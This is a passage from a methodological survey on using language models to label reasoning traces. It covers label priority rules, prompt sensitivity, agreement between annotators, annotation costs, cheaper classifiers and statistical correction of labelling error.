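On that subset, GPT-4.1 labelled 28.4% of the sentences Verify, while people labelled 20.3%. Most of the surplus were sentences that people had labelled Analyze or Implement. In the later study by Li, Fan and colleagues, the models made the opposite mistake, often labelling checks as Implement. One possible reason for the difference is the earlier guidebook's rule that a small arithmetic check inside the working is Analyze, which a model following the ordinary meaning of "check" would label Verify. Because models can overcount checks as well as undercount them, a researcher can't correct the totals just by raising them.

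### When two categories fit the same trace

Even when a guidebook defines every label clearly, two labels can apply to the same case, and someone has to choose between them. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured how much that choice can matter, using failure categories instead of functional labels.

Twelve models solved school-level word problems in eleven languages. A fixed annotator model, Claude Sonnet 5, which Beesetty calls the inspector, received each problem, the reference answer and the model's full response. It judged whether the answer was correct and looked for three kinds of failure:

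- **Compositional Collapse:** the model notices a required part of the problem, then drops it or misapplies it. In a problem where a rate changes halfway, for instance, it might mention the change and then calculate with the old rate throughout.
- **Reasoning Drift:** the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that spreads through the rest.
- **Format Instability:** the response breaks a required layout. This applied to only one group of problems.

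For each of the three kinds of failure, the inspector had to quote evidence from the response or write "none", so it could find several failures in one response. A program then gave each response a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first one with evidence. Responses with no evidence for any of the three went into a fourth category, Mismodeling.

Of the 2,316 graded records, 1,546 were failures. When the program tested for Collapse before Drift, Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. Beesetty then swapped the order of the two tests and reran the program on the same verdicts, and Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve.

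The breakdown of the evidence shows why:

| Evidence found | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Collapse only | 26.4% |
| Drift only | 14.9% |
| More than one category | 50.1% |
| None of the three | 8.5% |

Nearly all the responses in the third row had evidence for both Collapse and Drift. If the program tests for Collapse first, it labels those responses Collapse, and that category's share is 76.4%. If it tests for Collapse last, the share is 26.4%. Drift's share likewise ranges from 14.9% to 64.7%, depending on the order. Four categories can be arranged in 24 orders, but the program assigns Mismodeling only to responses that fit none of the other three, so only the order of those three matters. That leaves six distinct orders. Collapse is the most common failure in three of them and Drift in the other three.

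Weak models produced more responses with several failures, but even among the eight models that solved at least 10% of the problems, 38.7% of the failures had evidence for more than one category.

A program applied these orders to finished verdicts, so the results don't show whether a model favours labels near the top of the list in its prompt. The results are directly relevant to priority rules like the one Zhou and colleagues used, which labels a step that both reasons and verifies as Verification. Functional labels probably overlap less, because a sentence has less room for two functions than a long response has for two failures. If an annotator recorded every label that fits, a researcher could easily measure the overlap and report the share of segments in which a function occurs at all, which doesn't depend on a priority rule.

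### The same model with different instructions

Beesetty also had native speakers, one for each language, review a combined sample of 179 responses to see whether they found the same failures. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly with the inspector on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.932). For the 142 responses they judged wrong, they also decided whether the model had noticed a detail and then dropped or misused it, and their agreement with the inspector on this was barely above chance (kappa 0.093).

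To check whether the category was too vague to apply consistently, a second native speaker for each language judged the same 142 responses without seeing the first set of labels. On the 121 responses where both people gave a definite answer, they agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither one's kappa with the inspector exceeded 0.094. People could apply the category consistently, so the problem lay with the inspector or its prompt.

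Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the 142 responses again using the instructions that the people had received. Its kappa with the second group of reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 responses where both gave a definite answer. It found Collapse in 44.3% of them, close to the reviewers' rates of 40.5% and 42.1%. Its kappa with its own earlier labels was only 0.197. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the original prompt, agreed more closely with the inspector (kappa 0.333). In this case, rewriting the instructions changed the labels more than giving the original instructions to another strong model. Qwen2.5-32B, a much weaker model, hardly agreed with the inspector.

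Beesetty identifies four differences between the original prompt and the human instructions:

1. The prompt defined Collapse as dropping a part that the model had "noticed or invented". The human definition covered only noticing.
2. The prompt told the inspector to look for every kind of failure in every response, which may encourage it to find some. The people answered one yes-or-no question about a response they had already judged wrong.
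3. The people saw an example of Collapse, and the inspector did not.
4. The prompt told the inspector to judge against the reference answer.

The rerun removed all four at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It also let the model answer "Unclear", which it did for 26 of the 142 responses.

The fourth difference probably contributed to disagreement over two faulty problems. In the English source, each of Ibrahim's dogs has 13 puppies with spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations don't mention the spots. The translated problem's answer is 11%, while the reference answer is 89%. A model that had solved the problem as written therefore looked as if it had dropped a detail when compared with the reference answer. The inspector found Collapse in 27 of 32 responses to the faulty versions, while the two groups of reviewers found it in 4 and 8. The faulty problems explain only part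 of the disagreement, because the inspector's kappa with the first reviewers was still only 0.180 when the whole group of problems they came from was excluded.

Beesetty is the study's only author and also reviewed the responses in one of the languages. The problems had only eight underlying structures, Beesetty devised the failure categories, and the labels applied to whole responses. The two groups of reviewers saw the same example, which may have led both to read the definition narrowly. A functional label such as Verify is less open to interpretation than "noticed and then dropped", so new instructions might have less effect on how it is applied. Even so, when a model and people disagree about a label, researchers should give the model the people's instructions before blaming the model or the category.

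### Rewording the prompt and repeating the run

The human instructions differed from the original prompt in both meaning and wording. A stricter test would change only the wording. No one seems to have published such a test for functional labels on individual segments, or a measurement of how much those labels vary when the same prompt is run twice.

The closest is in *ReJump* (2025), which turns a trace into a tree of solution steps and records three kinds of move between them: calculation, backtracking and verification. Its researchers tested three prompts. One was the original, one listed the instructions for the three moves in a different order, and one expressed them in different words. They also ran the original prompt three times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance element in a model's output. For each of six measures of the tree's structure, they calculated

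prompt sensitivity = standard deviation across the three prompts / standard deviation across the three seeds.

A value near 1 means that rewording the prompt changes the measure about as much as running the same prompt again. ReJump treats this as a sign of robustness, but that holds only if repeated runs agree closely. If the number of verifications per trace varies widely between runs, rewording the prompt can change it just as widely and the value will still be near 1.

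Three values are also very few for estimating a standard deviation. If prompts and seeds had exactly the same effect and the results followed a normal distribution, the ratio would still come out above 2 about one time in five, and below a half equally often. The test can also miss changes in individual labels, because it compares summary measures of whole traces. For example, if a model using one prompt labels ten calculations as checks and misses ten real checks, the number of checks stays the same.

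Research on other kinds of text shows how much wording can matter. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt about investors in several ways meant to preserve its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms moved the results by 3.2 percentage points, which could have been chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and restructuring the clauses produced results that differed from the other versions by 8.4 to 28.1 points. Testing a labelling prompt only with synonyms could therefore understate how much its wording matters.

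*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports a smaller effect. GPT-5.4 rewrote a prompt for judging whether work tasks are exposed to automation, changing the wording, sentence structure and section order but keeping the permitted values and numeric thresholds. With the three new versions, the annotator model gave the same yes-or-no label as with the original prompt for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of 1,000 tasks. The fixed thresholds may have helped keep the labels consistent, because they leave less to the annotator's judgement. Few guidebooks for reasoning traces contain anything as exact. Some of the labels that changed might also have changed if the original prompt had been run again.

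Labels can differ greatly between runs of the same prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran identical prompts five times on 100 samples per model. With the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is) at 0.7, agreement between runs was only 0.39, measured by Fleiss' kappa. Labels from a single run at that setting would therefore depend partly on chance, even if the prompt stayed the same.

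Human annotators are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery* cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though they confirmed that the task was the same. It is more reasonable to judge a model against a drop of that size than to expect perfect stability.

### Agreement between annotator models

Researchers often use a second annotator model to check the first. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared labels from GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a keyword search. They used three labels: reflection (checking earlier reasoning or stating uncertainty), backtracking (switching to another strategy) and others. Each pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of the steps, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94%. The researchers take this as evidence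 that their labels are reliable.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because annotators can agree on a wrong label when the prompt leaves out the information that makes the label difficult. The annotator saw one step at a time, without the surrounding text, and had to answer "others" if it couldn't decide. If each sentence of the example trace about multiples of 6 were a step, "6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54" would look like plain multiplication. All three models would probably answer "others" and miss that the step is a check.

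The keyword search agreed with the models almost as well as some models agreed with each other. It looks for phrases such as "Wait", "make sure" and "another way", so the models may have relied on similar words. The search can also miss obvious cases. It would find no reflection in the example trace because "double-check" is not on its list.

The paper reports no kappa. If 80% of the labels were "others", 12% "reflection" and 8% "backtracking", two annotators who chose labels at random in those proportions would agree 66% of the time. Agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.56, and 94% would give 0.82. These proportions are invented, but much of a real trace is ordinary working, most of which belongs under "others".

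*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) used three small open models from different developers as annotators: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model received the whole trace, already divided into sentences, and chose one of six behaviours for each sentence. The final label was the majority vote. Agreement between the models on single sentences was high for their size, with a kappa of 0.72. They disagreed mostly about whether a sentence was self-correction or strategy shifting, because "No, that's wrong" can introduce either a repair or a new approach.

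As described, the scheme has no label for ordinary calculation. A sentence such as "50/6 is about 8.33, so there are 8" doesn't restate the problem, check anything, express doubt or change course. Either the models had to assign such sentences to one of the six behaviours, or they had another option that the paper doesn't mention. A large leftover category would affect the kappa, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' scheme.

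The three models agreed better on how often each behaviour occurred in a problem's traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. This correlation is relevant because Gjølbye and colleagues then studied these rates, but it compares only how the models rank the problems. If one model found twice as many checks as another in every problem, their rank correlation for checking would still be 1. A study that reports what percentage of the reasoning is checking would also need the models to agree on the amounts.

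On the full ReasoningFlow scheme, the five models that Lee and colleagues tested differed far more on links than on segment labels, so a weaker annotator does only slightly worse on segment labels but much worse on links. Zhang and colleagues' 94% is not enough to conclude that any strong model will do for a more demanding scheme.

### Why coarse schemes look more stable

Merging labels removes all disagreements between them. In the made-up example below, two annotators label the same 100 segments as Implement, Analyze or Verify.

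| What the annotators chose | Segments |
|---|---|
| Both Implement | 35 |
| Both Analyze | 25 |
| Both Verify | 10 |
| One Implement, the other Analyze | 20 |
| One Implement, the other Verify | 10 |

In this example, two annotators agree on 70 of 100 segments. If the disagreements divide equally in both directions, chance agreement is 39.5% and kappa is 0.50. Merging Implement and Analyze into "other" removes the 20 disagreements between those two labels, which raises raw agreement to 90% and kappa to 0.61.

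Merging the other labels raises overall agreement but doesn't make either annotator better at finding checks. The two still agree on only ten of the 20 segments that at least one of them labeled Verify, and F1 for Verify is 0.67 under both schemes. Merging does no harm if someone only wants to count checks, but the higher agreement is no reason to trust the count more.

Merging labels never lowers raw agreement, because two annotators who chose the same label before the merge still match after it. It can lower kappa, though, because it also raises the agreement expected by chance. For example, if the annotators mostly confuse Verify with Implement, merging Implement with Analyze leaves those disagreements in place and makes chance matches more likely.

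A scheme with few labels can still be hard to apply, as with the three paragraph labels in the study by Li, Zhang and colleagues. Merging categories makes labels more stable when annotators often confuse those categories and the remaining boundaries are clear.

### A test for a labelling prompt

Before labelling a corpus, a research group can test how much its labels depend on these choices by running a few variations on a sample. About 30 whole traces would be a sensible minimum, since sentences from the same trace resemble each other. The sample should cover every source model and type of problem, and exclude traces the group used to write its prompt. In Beesetty's study, an early sample covering six of the eleven languages showed almost no difference between how often the inspector and the people found Collapse, but the first reviews to come back were for languages in which the models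 did best.

| What to vary | How | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Run the final prompt five times in fresh sessions | Variation between runs |
| Wording | Write five paraphrases, including some with restructured sentences | Dependence on phrasing |
| Label order | List the same definitions in five random orders | Preference for labels in certain positions |
| Priority rule | Record every label that fits, then apply the rule in different orders | Effect of forcing one label per segment |
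| Annotator | Give the same prompt to two models from other developers | Dependence on one model |

The repeated runs come first because the other results are hard to interpret without them. If two identical runs agree on 95% of segments and runs with two paraphrased prompts agree on 88%, about 5 of the 12 points of disagreement would have occurred anyway, and the wording accounts for the other 7. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), which applies a similar test to ancient myths, each model divided and labelled the texts ten times in new chats. The researchers recorded the exact model version and date of each run, which is useful because companies update models without changing their names.

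Another model can write the paraphrases. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in automated text annotation, used OpenAI's o3 and instructed it to add no new information and keep the permitted labels unchanged. A person should still compare the definitions, because a small slip can alter a category. For example, changing "noticed" to "noticed or invented" looks minor but makes the category cover more responses. It also helps to change the order and the wording separately. Each paraphrase in *Global Automation Atlas* changed both, so we can't tell from the results which had the greater effect.

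With a sample of 30 traces, the whole test takes about 40% of the work of labelling a corpus the size of ReasoningFlow's once. Five repeated runs, five paraphrases and five label orders make 15 passes through the sample, and two other annotators add one each, for a total of 510 labelled traces. Changing the priority rule requires no further model calls.

For each variation, the group should report kappa and the share of segments under each label. The shares often matter more for the conclusions. If the share labeled Verify ranges from 18% to 27% across paraphrases of the prompt, a five-point difference between two source models could easily come from the prompt. The same difference is much harder to attribute to the prompt if the share stays between 20% and 21%.

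People also need to label the sample, using the same instructions as the model, because stable labels can be wrong. A keyword search, for example, gives identical results every time, even when they are wrong. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) used 20 prompts with the same meaning to sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for. One of the least accurate prompts still agreed with some of the others on up to 71% of the questions. If paraphrased prompts produce different labels, researchers can use the human labels to choose a prompt, as long as they choose before seeing how each one affects their findings.

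## What annotation costs at scale, and what cheaper methods give up

The stability test in the previous section takes 17 passes through a sample of traces, and a full corpus can contain over a thousand traces, so cost affects how a group annotates. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, with a higher price for output (everything the model writes) than for input (everything in the prompt). The bill depends heavily on how many times the same text goes into a prompt.

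### Counting the tokens

Suppose a trace has N segments of t tokens each, and the guidebook has G tokens. If the annotator labels the whole trace in one call, it receives the guidebook and the trace once:

input = G + Nt

If it labels one segment per call and each call includes all the text up to that segment, the first call has G + t tokens, the second has G + 2t, and the last has G + Nt. Together they come to

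input = NG + tN(N + 1)/2, or about NG + tN²/2

QwQ-32B's traces for AIME problems averaged about 456 segments. Assume 25 tokens per segment and a guidebook of 3,000 tokens:

- **One call:** 3,000 + 456 × 25 = 14,400 tokens
- **One call per segment:** 456 × 3,000 + 25 × 456² / 2 = about 4.0 million tokens

The second design uses about 275 times as much input, and the gap widens as traces get longer. For a trace twice this length, the single call uses 25,800 tokens, compared with 13.1 million for the separate calls.

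One intermediate design includes only the 20 most recent segments in each call. It uses 1.6 million tokens in total, but the annotator can't connect a check to a result from further back. Another labels 20 segments per call and includes all the earlier text, which takes about 207,000 tokens and lets the annotator make those connections.

The output is much shorter if the annotator returns only numbers and labels. At ten tokens per segment, that is 4,560 tokens with either design, whereas an annotator that copies out the trace and inserts tags must write at least 11,400. For most of the models below, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so the copied text alone would cost about four times as much as the whole prompt.

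### Prices, caching and batches

The table applies late-2026 prices from Anthropic's *Pricing*, Google, Google Cloud and OpenAI's *Pricing* to the trace of 456 segments. Prices are per million tokens. The last two columns assume 4,560 output tokens and no discounts.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Trace in one call | One call per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.004 | $0.40 |
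| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 | $0.03 | $2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.07 | $7.98 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.15 | $15.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $0.37 | $39.90 |

Gemini 4 Argon is half price until 30 November 2026, and the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles on 1 January 2027. Annotation can also cost more if the annotator is a reasoning model, because providers such as Google bill thinking tokens as output. At Sonnet's output price, 10,000 thinking tokens would add $0.10 to a call that otherwise costs $0.07.

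Most of Anthropic's recent models have a context window (the most text a model can handle at once) of a million tokens, so a single trace fits easily. Putting several traces in one call avoids repeating the guidebook, but this saves little and can raise the cost. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for any request with a prompt of over 100,000 tokens. Eight of the example traces with one guidebook come to 94,200 tokens and cost about one cent in input. Adding a ninth takes the prompt over 100,000 tokens and raises the input cost to more than five cents.

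With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and 5% of the normal price each time a call reuses it. When the annotator labels one segment per call, almost all of each prompt repeats the previous one, so caching cuts the cost of labeling the example trace from $7.98 to about $0.48.

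To get this saving, the prompt has to start with the guidebook and end with the new segment, and the calls have to run one after another. Alternatively, every prompt can start with the guidebook and the whole trace, with only the number of the segment to label changing. This costs about $0.74, but the annotator also receives the text after each segment, and the other calls can run at the same time once the first has stored the text.

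Anthropic and Google also halve their prices for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and waits for the results. This suits annotation because nobody needs the labels immediately. Anthropic lets customers combine the batch and caching discounts, but requests in a batch may run in any order, so the text may already be cached for fewer of them.

### What ReasoningFlow paid

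Lee, Agarwal and colleagues are among the few groups that publish their annotation costs, and they include token counts. They first ran all 1,260 traces with Google's Pro model for the links and the cheaper Flash model for everything else. Annotation failed three times in a row for 289 traces, which they attribute to an unstable connection to the Pro model. They annotated those traces in a second pass using only Flash.

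| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Reported cost | Cost if every token had the Pro price | Cost if every token had the Flash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, Pro and Flash | 442 million | 12.3 million | $1,032.98 | $1,031.60 | $257.90 |
| Second pass, Flash only | 754 million | 5.2 million | $1,571.59 | $1,570.40 | $392.60 |

The last two columns use the paper's prices, which were $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Pro, and $0.50 and $3 for Flash. For the second pass, the Pro price gives 754 × $2 + 5.2 × $12 = $1,570.40. Both reported totals match the Pro price for every token, although Flash did part of the work in the first pass and all of it in the second. The paper does not explain this. If the token counts and the description of the second pass are right, that pass should have cost about $393.

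Taken at face value, the total is $2,604.57, or about $2.07 per trace and one cent per segment. The cost varies widely between traces. The second pass covered 23% of the traces but used 63% of the input tokens. One likely reason is that long traces failed more often, since finding the links for each segment takes a separate call. Long traces also use far more input, as the formula shows.

The second pass also affected quality. On the hand-labelled traces, Flash did about as well as Pro on segment labels at a quarter of the price, but its F1 for links was 0.583, against Pro's 0.646. The links in almost a quarter of the corpus, possibly including many of the longest traces, therefore came from the model that was less accurate on links.

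### Compared with human labour

At ten seconds per segment, one person would need 688 hours to label ReasoningFlow's 247,700 segments. The reported total cost of annotating them with a model, which also includes segmenting the traces and finding the links, is equivalent to $3.79 per hour of that human labeling time. For Claude's coding in the think-aloud study by Wurgaft and colleagues, the equivalent cost is nine cents per hour.

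Labels alone now cost much less. With Sonnet 5.5, one call per trace and the same assumptions as before, labelling a corpus the size of ReasoningFlow's would cost about $45, or half that in batches, plus any thinking tokens. If two people each labelled a gold set of 2,000 segments, they would need about 11 hours combined even at ten seconds per segment, not counting time spent writing a guidebook and settling disagreements. For a project of this size, the human work needed to test the labels probably costs more than the labels.

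Saving $45 is therefore not enough to justify worse labels. A cheaper method makes more sense when there are millions of traces, when labels are needed while the source model is still writing, or when the data can't leave a group's own computers.

### Trained classifiers, keywords and small open models

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested several cheaper classifiers, using 70% of their hand-labelled sentences for training and the rest for testing. The best was BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they trained further to choose among the seven episode labels. It agreed with the human labels on 73.2% of the test sentences (kappa 0.671). GPT-4.1, given the guidebook and examples, agreed on 80.5% (kappa 0.764). RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, scored 73.0%, and three simpler classifiers that used embeddings from Google's Gemini scored between 58.7% and 70.4%.

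BERT runs on an ordinary computer at almost no cost and gives the same labels every time. The confusion matrices, which count how often each model chose each label in place of the human one, show what it gives up:

| Results for Verify | GPT-4.1 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Human Verify labels that the model also chose | 91% | 74% |
| Model's Verify labels that match the human label | 65% | 70% |
| Share of sentences the model labelled Verify | 28.4% | 19.4% |
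| Share of sentences people labelled Verify | 20.3% | 18.4% |

BERT missed about a quarter of the checks, so it would be a poor choice for collecting every checking passage. But it wrongly added about as many checks as it missed, so its estimate of the total amount of checking came much closer to the human figure. The two kinds of error may not cancel out on other traces.

The figures in the last row should be identical if both models labelled the same test sentences. They differ by more than rounding can explain, and so do the human shares for some other labels. BERT's correct labels in its matrix also add up to 72.3%, not 73.2%. The seven-percentage-point difference between the models is therefore only approximate. BERT's score may also be too high. If the researchers split the data by sentence and not by response, BERT trained on sentences from the same responses it was tested on.

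BERT can process at most 512 tokens at a time, or about 20 segments of the assumed length, so a long trace or a guidebook won't fit. It also needs new training data when the label scheme changes, while a prompted model needs only a new prompt. A group can have an expensive model label the training data, but BERT will then learn that model's mistakes too.

Keyword matching needs no training, but it misses any check that uses words not on its list. Small open models are more flexible, and a group can run them on its own hardware and keep the exact version, so a company's update can't change the results. But agreement among the three small models that Gjølbye and colleagues used doesn't show that they agree with people, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed poorly with a human annotator when it had to choose the passages as well as label them.

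### ReasonOps: grouping sentences by their first words

The cheapest methods described so far still need a list of labels or keywords. Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, derived their categories from the traces. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight sets of problems, including mathematics, science and coding, and grouped the sentences by how they begin:

1. A program takes the first three words of each sentence, ignoring numbers and symbols. "Wait, let me check" becomes "wait let me".
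2. It keeps an opening if it occurs in at least 100 traces and three sets of problems, and if all three words are among the 2,000 most common in the corpus. The last condition removes phrases such as "the double bond", which say more about chemistry than about reasoning. This left 5,464 openings.
3. Each sentence with one of these openings starts a new segment, which continues until the next such sentence.
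4. A small model turns each opening into an embedding. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, so that each embedding is in the group whose average is closest to it.
5. To label a trace, the program looks up the group of each segment's opening in a table.

The researchers settled on seven groups, called operators: Initiating ("let me think"), Qualifying ("but the problem"), Grounding ("the question is"), Inferring ("so the answer"), Hypothesizing ("alternatively perhaps"), Backtracking ("wait no") and Constraining ("we need to"). Finding the groups took less than five minutes, and labelling the whole corpus took less than two. Labelling it with one model call per trace would cost roughly $1,600 at Sonnet 5.5's prices if the traces were as long as ReasoningFlow's.

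The paper calls the method unsupervised and annotation-free. No person labelled any segments, but the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels to choose the number of groups. They tried every number from six to eleven and chose seven, which agreed best with Claude's labels. Seven groups gave a kappa of 0.693, and the others gave between 0.558 and 0.648. Claude also named and described the groups.

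To test whether the groups made sense, Lee, Queen and Zou asked three models to assign 350 unseen segments to them. The prompts included each group's name, description and 12 most typical openings. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right group for 76.0% of segments, GPT-5.4 Mini for 71.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 69.7%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. A model could do well by matching the start of a segment to the listed openings, so the scores show that the groups are recognisable but provide little evidence that an operator describes what the segment does.

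A labelled trace printed in the paper gives some reason for doubt. A sentence beginning "Therefore, the possible integer roots" is labelled Hypothesizing and one beginning "Therefore, the only integer roots" is labelled Qualifying, although both draw a conclusion. None of the operators covers checking, either. The paper says that the embeddings separate "let me think" from "let me verify", but its table lists both under Initiating.

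In the trace about multiples of 6, the program probably wouldn't give the check its own segment. "But I should double-check" comes in the middle of a sentence, where the program doesn't look, and the only word in "6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54" is "and". If "we need the" and "the answer is" were the only openings in the table, the program would split the trace into two segments and put both the calculation and the entire check in the first.

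Even so, the operators help predict whether an answer is correct. Lee, Queen and Zou trained a small model to tell correct answers from wrong ones using only the sequence of operators in each trace. Averaged over problems, it ranked a correct attempt above a wrong attempt at the same problem 70.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. Counting segments that begin with "wait" achieved 60.3%, and trace length achieved 55.1%. The attempts came from 12 models of different ability, so the small model may have succeeded partly by recognising which of them wrote each trace. A separate classifier identified the source model 79.9% of the time, although it also used the wording of the openings.

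### Sending only the uncertain segments to an expensive model

In a cascade, a cheap annotator labels every segment and gives each label a confidence score, and an expensive one relabels only the segments that score below a threshold. A trained classifier such as BERT gives each label a probability, which can serve as the score. With prompted models, a group can run two cheap ones and treat disagreement as uncertainty.

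Suppose a cheap classifier labels 732 of 1,000 segments correctly, and the expensive model would label 805 correctly. The 300 segments with the lowest scores go to the expensive model. In this invented example, the result depends on how well the scores pick out the mistakes:

| | Correct among the 700 kept | Correct among the 300 sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores pick out many of the mistakes | 600 | 200 | 800 |
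| Scores are no better than chance | 512 | 242 | 754 |

In the first row, the cascade comes close to the expensive model's accuracy while sending it only 30% of the segments. The expensive model labels only 200 of those 300 segments correctly, because segments that are hard for one annotator are often hard for another. In the second row, the cascade closes less than a third of the accuracy gap between the two models. A group can tell which case applies by checking on its gold set whether labels with higher scores are more often correct. It should choose the threshold on one set of gold traces and test the final labels on another.

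The saving also depends on how the segments are sent to the expensive model. With one call per segment and no caching, sending 30% of them cuts the cost of using that model by about 70%. With one call per trace, the prompt still has to include the guidebook and the whole trace, so only the output shrinks. For the example trace and Sonnet 5.5, this lowers the cost by roughly 40%, from 7.4 cents to about 4.3. If the uncertain segments are concentrated in a few traces, sending only those traces, in full, would save more.

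A cascade cannot correct mistakes that the cheaper model makes with high confidence. If that model confidently labels "6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54" as ordinary calculation, the segment is never sent to the expensive model, which might have labelled it correctly as a check. Sending the expensive model a random sample of the confident segments too, perhaps one in twenty, would show how common such mistakes are.

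## How labelling errors affect conclusions, and how to correct for them

Researchers usually use segment labels to estimate a share, such as how much of a trace is checking, or to compare source models, so the direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Segments wrongly labelled as checking offset missed checking segments only if the two errors are equally common. Otherwise the estimated share is wrong, and labelling more traces will not correct it.

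### How an accurate annotator gets a share wrong

The table reduces GPT-4.1's confusion matrix from the test by Li, Zhang and colleagues to one label, checking. It shows how GPT-4.1 could be 80.5% accurate and still overstate the amount of checking. The numbers are percentages of all sentences, and they add up to 99.8 because of rounding.

| | GPT-4.1 chose Verify | GPT-4.1 chose another label | Total |
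|---|---|---|---|
| People chose Verify | 18.5 | 1.8 | 20.3 |
| People chose another label | 9.9 | 69.6 | 79.5 |
| Total | 28.4 | 71.4 | 99.8 |

GPT-4.1 failed to label 1.8 percentage points of real checking and wrongly labelled 9.9 points of other text as checking, so its estimate of the share of checking is 8.1 points too high. Both kinds of error lower accuracy, but they offset each other in the share.

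Two annotators can also have the same accuracy and disagree about a share. The table compares GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 on the olympiad traces that people labelled for Li, Fan and colleagues. (Their matrices contain 7,799 sentences, not the 7,067 the paper gives for the gold set, but the reported accuracies match the matrices.)

| | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | – | 86.3% | 86.1% |
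| Analyze | 18.0% | 14.3% | 20.0% |
| Implement | 34.2% | 38.2% | 34.2% |
| Explore | 8.4% | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Verify | 14.7% | 16.0% | 11.0% |

A study that used GPT-5 to label one source model's traces and GPT-4.1 to label another's could find a five-point gap in checking even if the texts were identical. The most common confusion can also mislead about the direction of the bias. GPT-5 overcounted checks, adding 253 false ones and missing 152, even though it usually labelled the missed ones as Implement, which suggests an undercount.

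### Correcting a share with measured error rates

If the error rates are known, a little algebra removes the bias. Let p be the true share of checking, s the proportion of real checks that the annotator finds, and f the proportion of other segments that it wrongly calls checks. The share it reports, q, is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For GPT-4.1 in the first table, s = 18.5/20.3 = 0.911 and f = 9.9/79.5 = 0.125. Applying the formula to its reported share of 28.4% gives about 20%, as it must, because the error rates came from the same sentences. The formula becomes useful on text that nobody has labelled by hand. If GPT-4.1 labelled 35% of a new set of sentences Verify, the corrected estimate would be (0.350 − 0.125) / (0.911 − 0.125), or 28.6%. With several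 labels, there is one equation per label, and they can be solved together by inverting the matrix of error rates.

The correction assumes that s and f stay the same in the new text, which may not hold. On the SAT traces, GPT-4.1 found 91% of the checks and wrongly labelled 12.5% of the other sentences as checks. On the olympiad traces, where the problems, source models and guidebook were all different, those rates were 68% and 1.1%. GPT-4.1 labelled 11.0% of the olympiad text as checking, and correcting that share with the SAT rates would give an impossible −1.9%.

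Error rates can also differ between source models in one study. On the gold set, GPT-5 wrongly labelled 3.8% of the non-Verify sentences as Verify. If that rate held for every source model, every Verify share would be at least 3.8%, even for a model that never checked its work. But the share was 3.39% for Qwen-2.5-32B and 3.42% for Qwen-3-32B without its reasoning mode, and the latter's share was 0.00% on 50 grade-school problems. The comparison is inexact because the shares count tokens and the error rates count sentences, but GPT-5 evidently made this error less often in these models' plainer answers.

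Correcting one source model's results with error rates measured on another can make them misleading. In an invented example, 20% of the sentences from both model A and model B are checks, and the annotator finds 91% of the checks in each. It also wrongly labels 12.5% of model A's other sentences as checks, but only 5% of model B's. The researcher measures the error rates on A and uses them to correct the results for both models.

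| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Reported share | 28.2% | 22.2% | 6.0 points |
| After correction with A's rates | 20.0% | 12.4% | 7.6 points |

The correction makes the false gap larger because it divides every gap, whether it comes from the source models or from the annotator, by s − f, which is less than 1.

A correction also requires both error rates, but many checks measure only one kind of labelling mistake. Lee and colleagues reviewed 153 steps that their model judge had flagged as wrong. They judged 94 to be clear errors, 29 to be errors to some extent and 30 not to be errors. This shows how reliable the judge's flags are, but not how many errors it missed, so it can't be used to correct the total number of errors.

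### Which gaps between models survive

When the labelling error rates for each source model are uncertain, a researcher can calculate how much those rates would have to differ between models to produce the observed gap if there were no true difference.

Li, Fan and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare how much models explore, and found a gap between the open reasoning models and the others. The closest models on either side of the gap are DeepSeek-R1, with 9.2% of its text labelled as exploring, and GPT-4o, with 2.6%. On the gold set, GPT-5 found 90.8% of the exploring sentences and wrongly labelled 1.2% of the others as exploring. If R1 really explored as little as GPT-4o, GPT-5 would have had to mislabel about 8% of R1's other text as exploring, nearly seven times the measured rate. If GPT-4o really explored as much as R1, GPT-5 would have had to miss at least 70% of GPT-4o's exploring.

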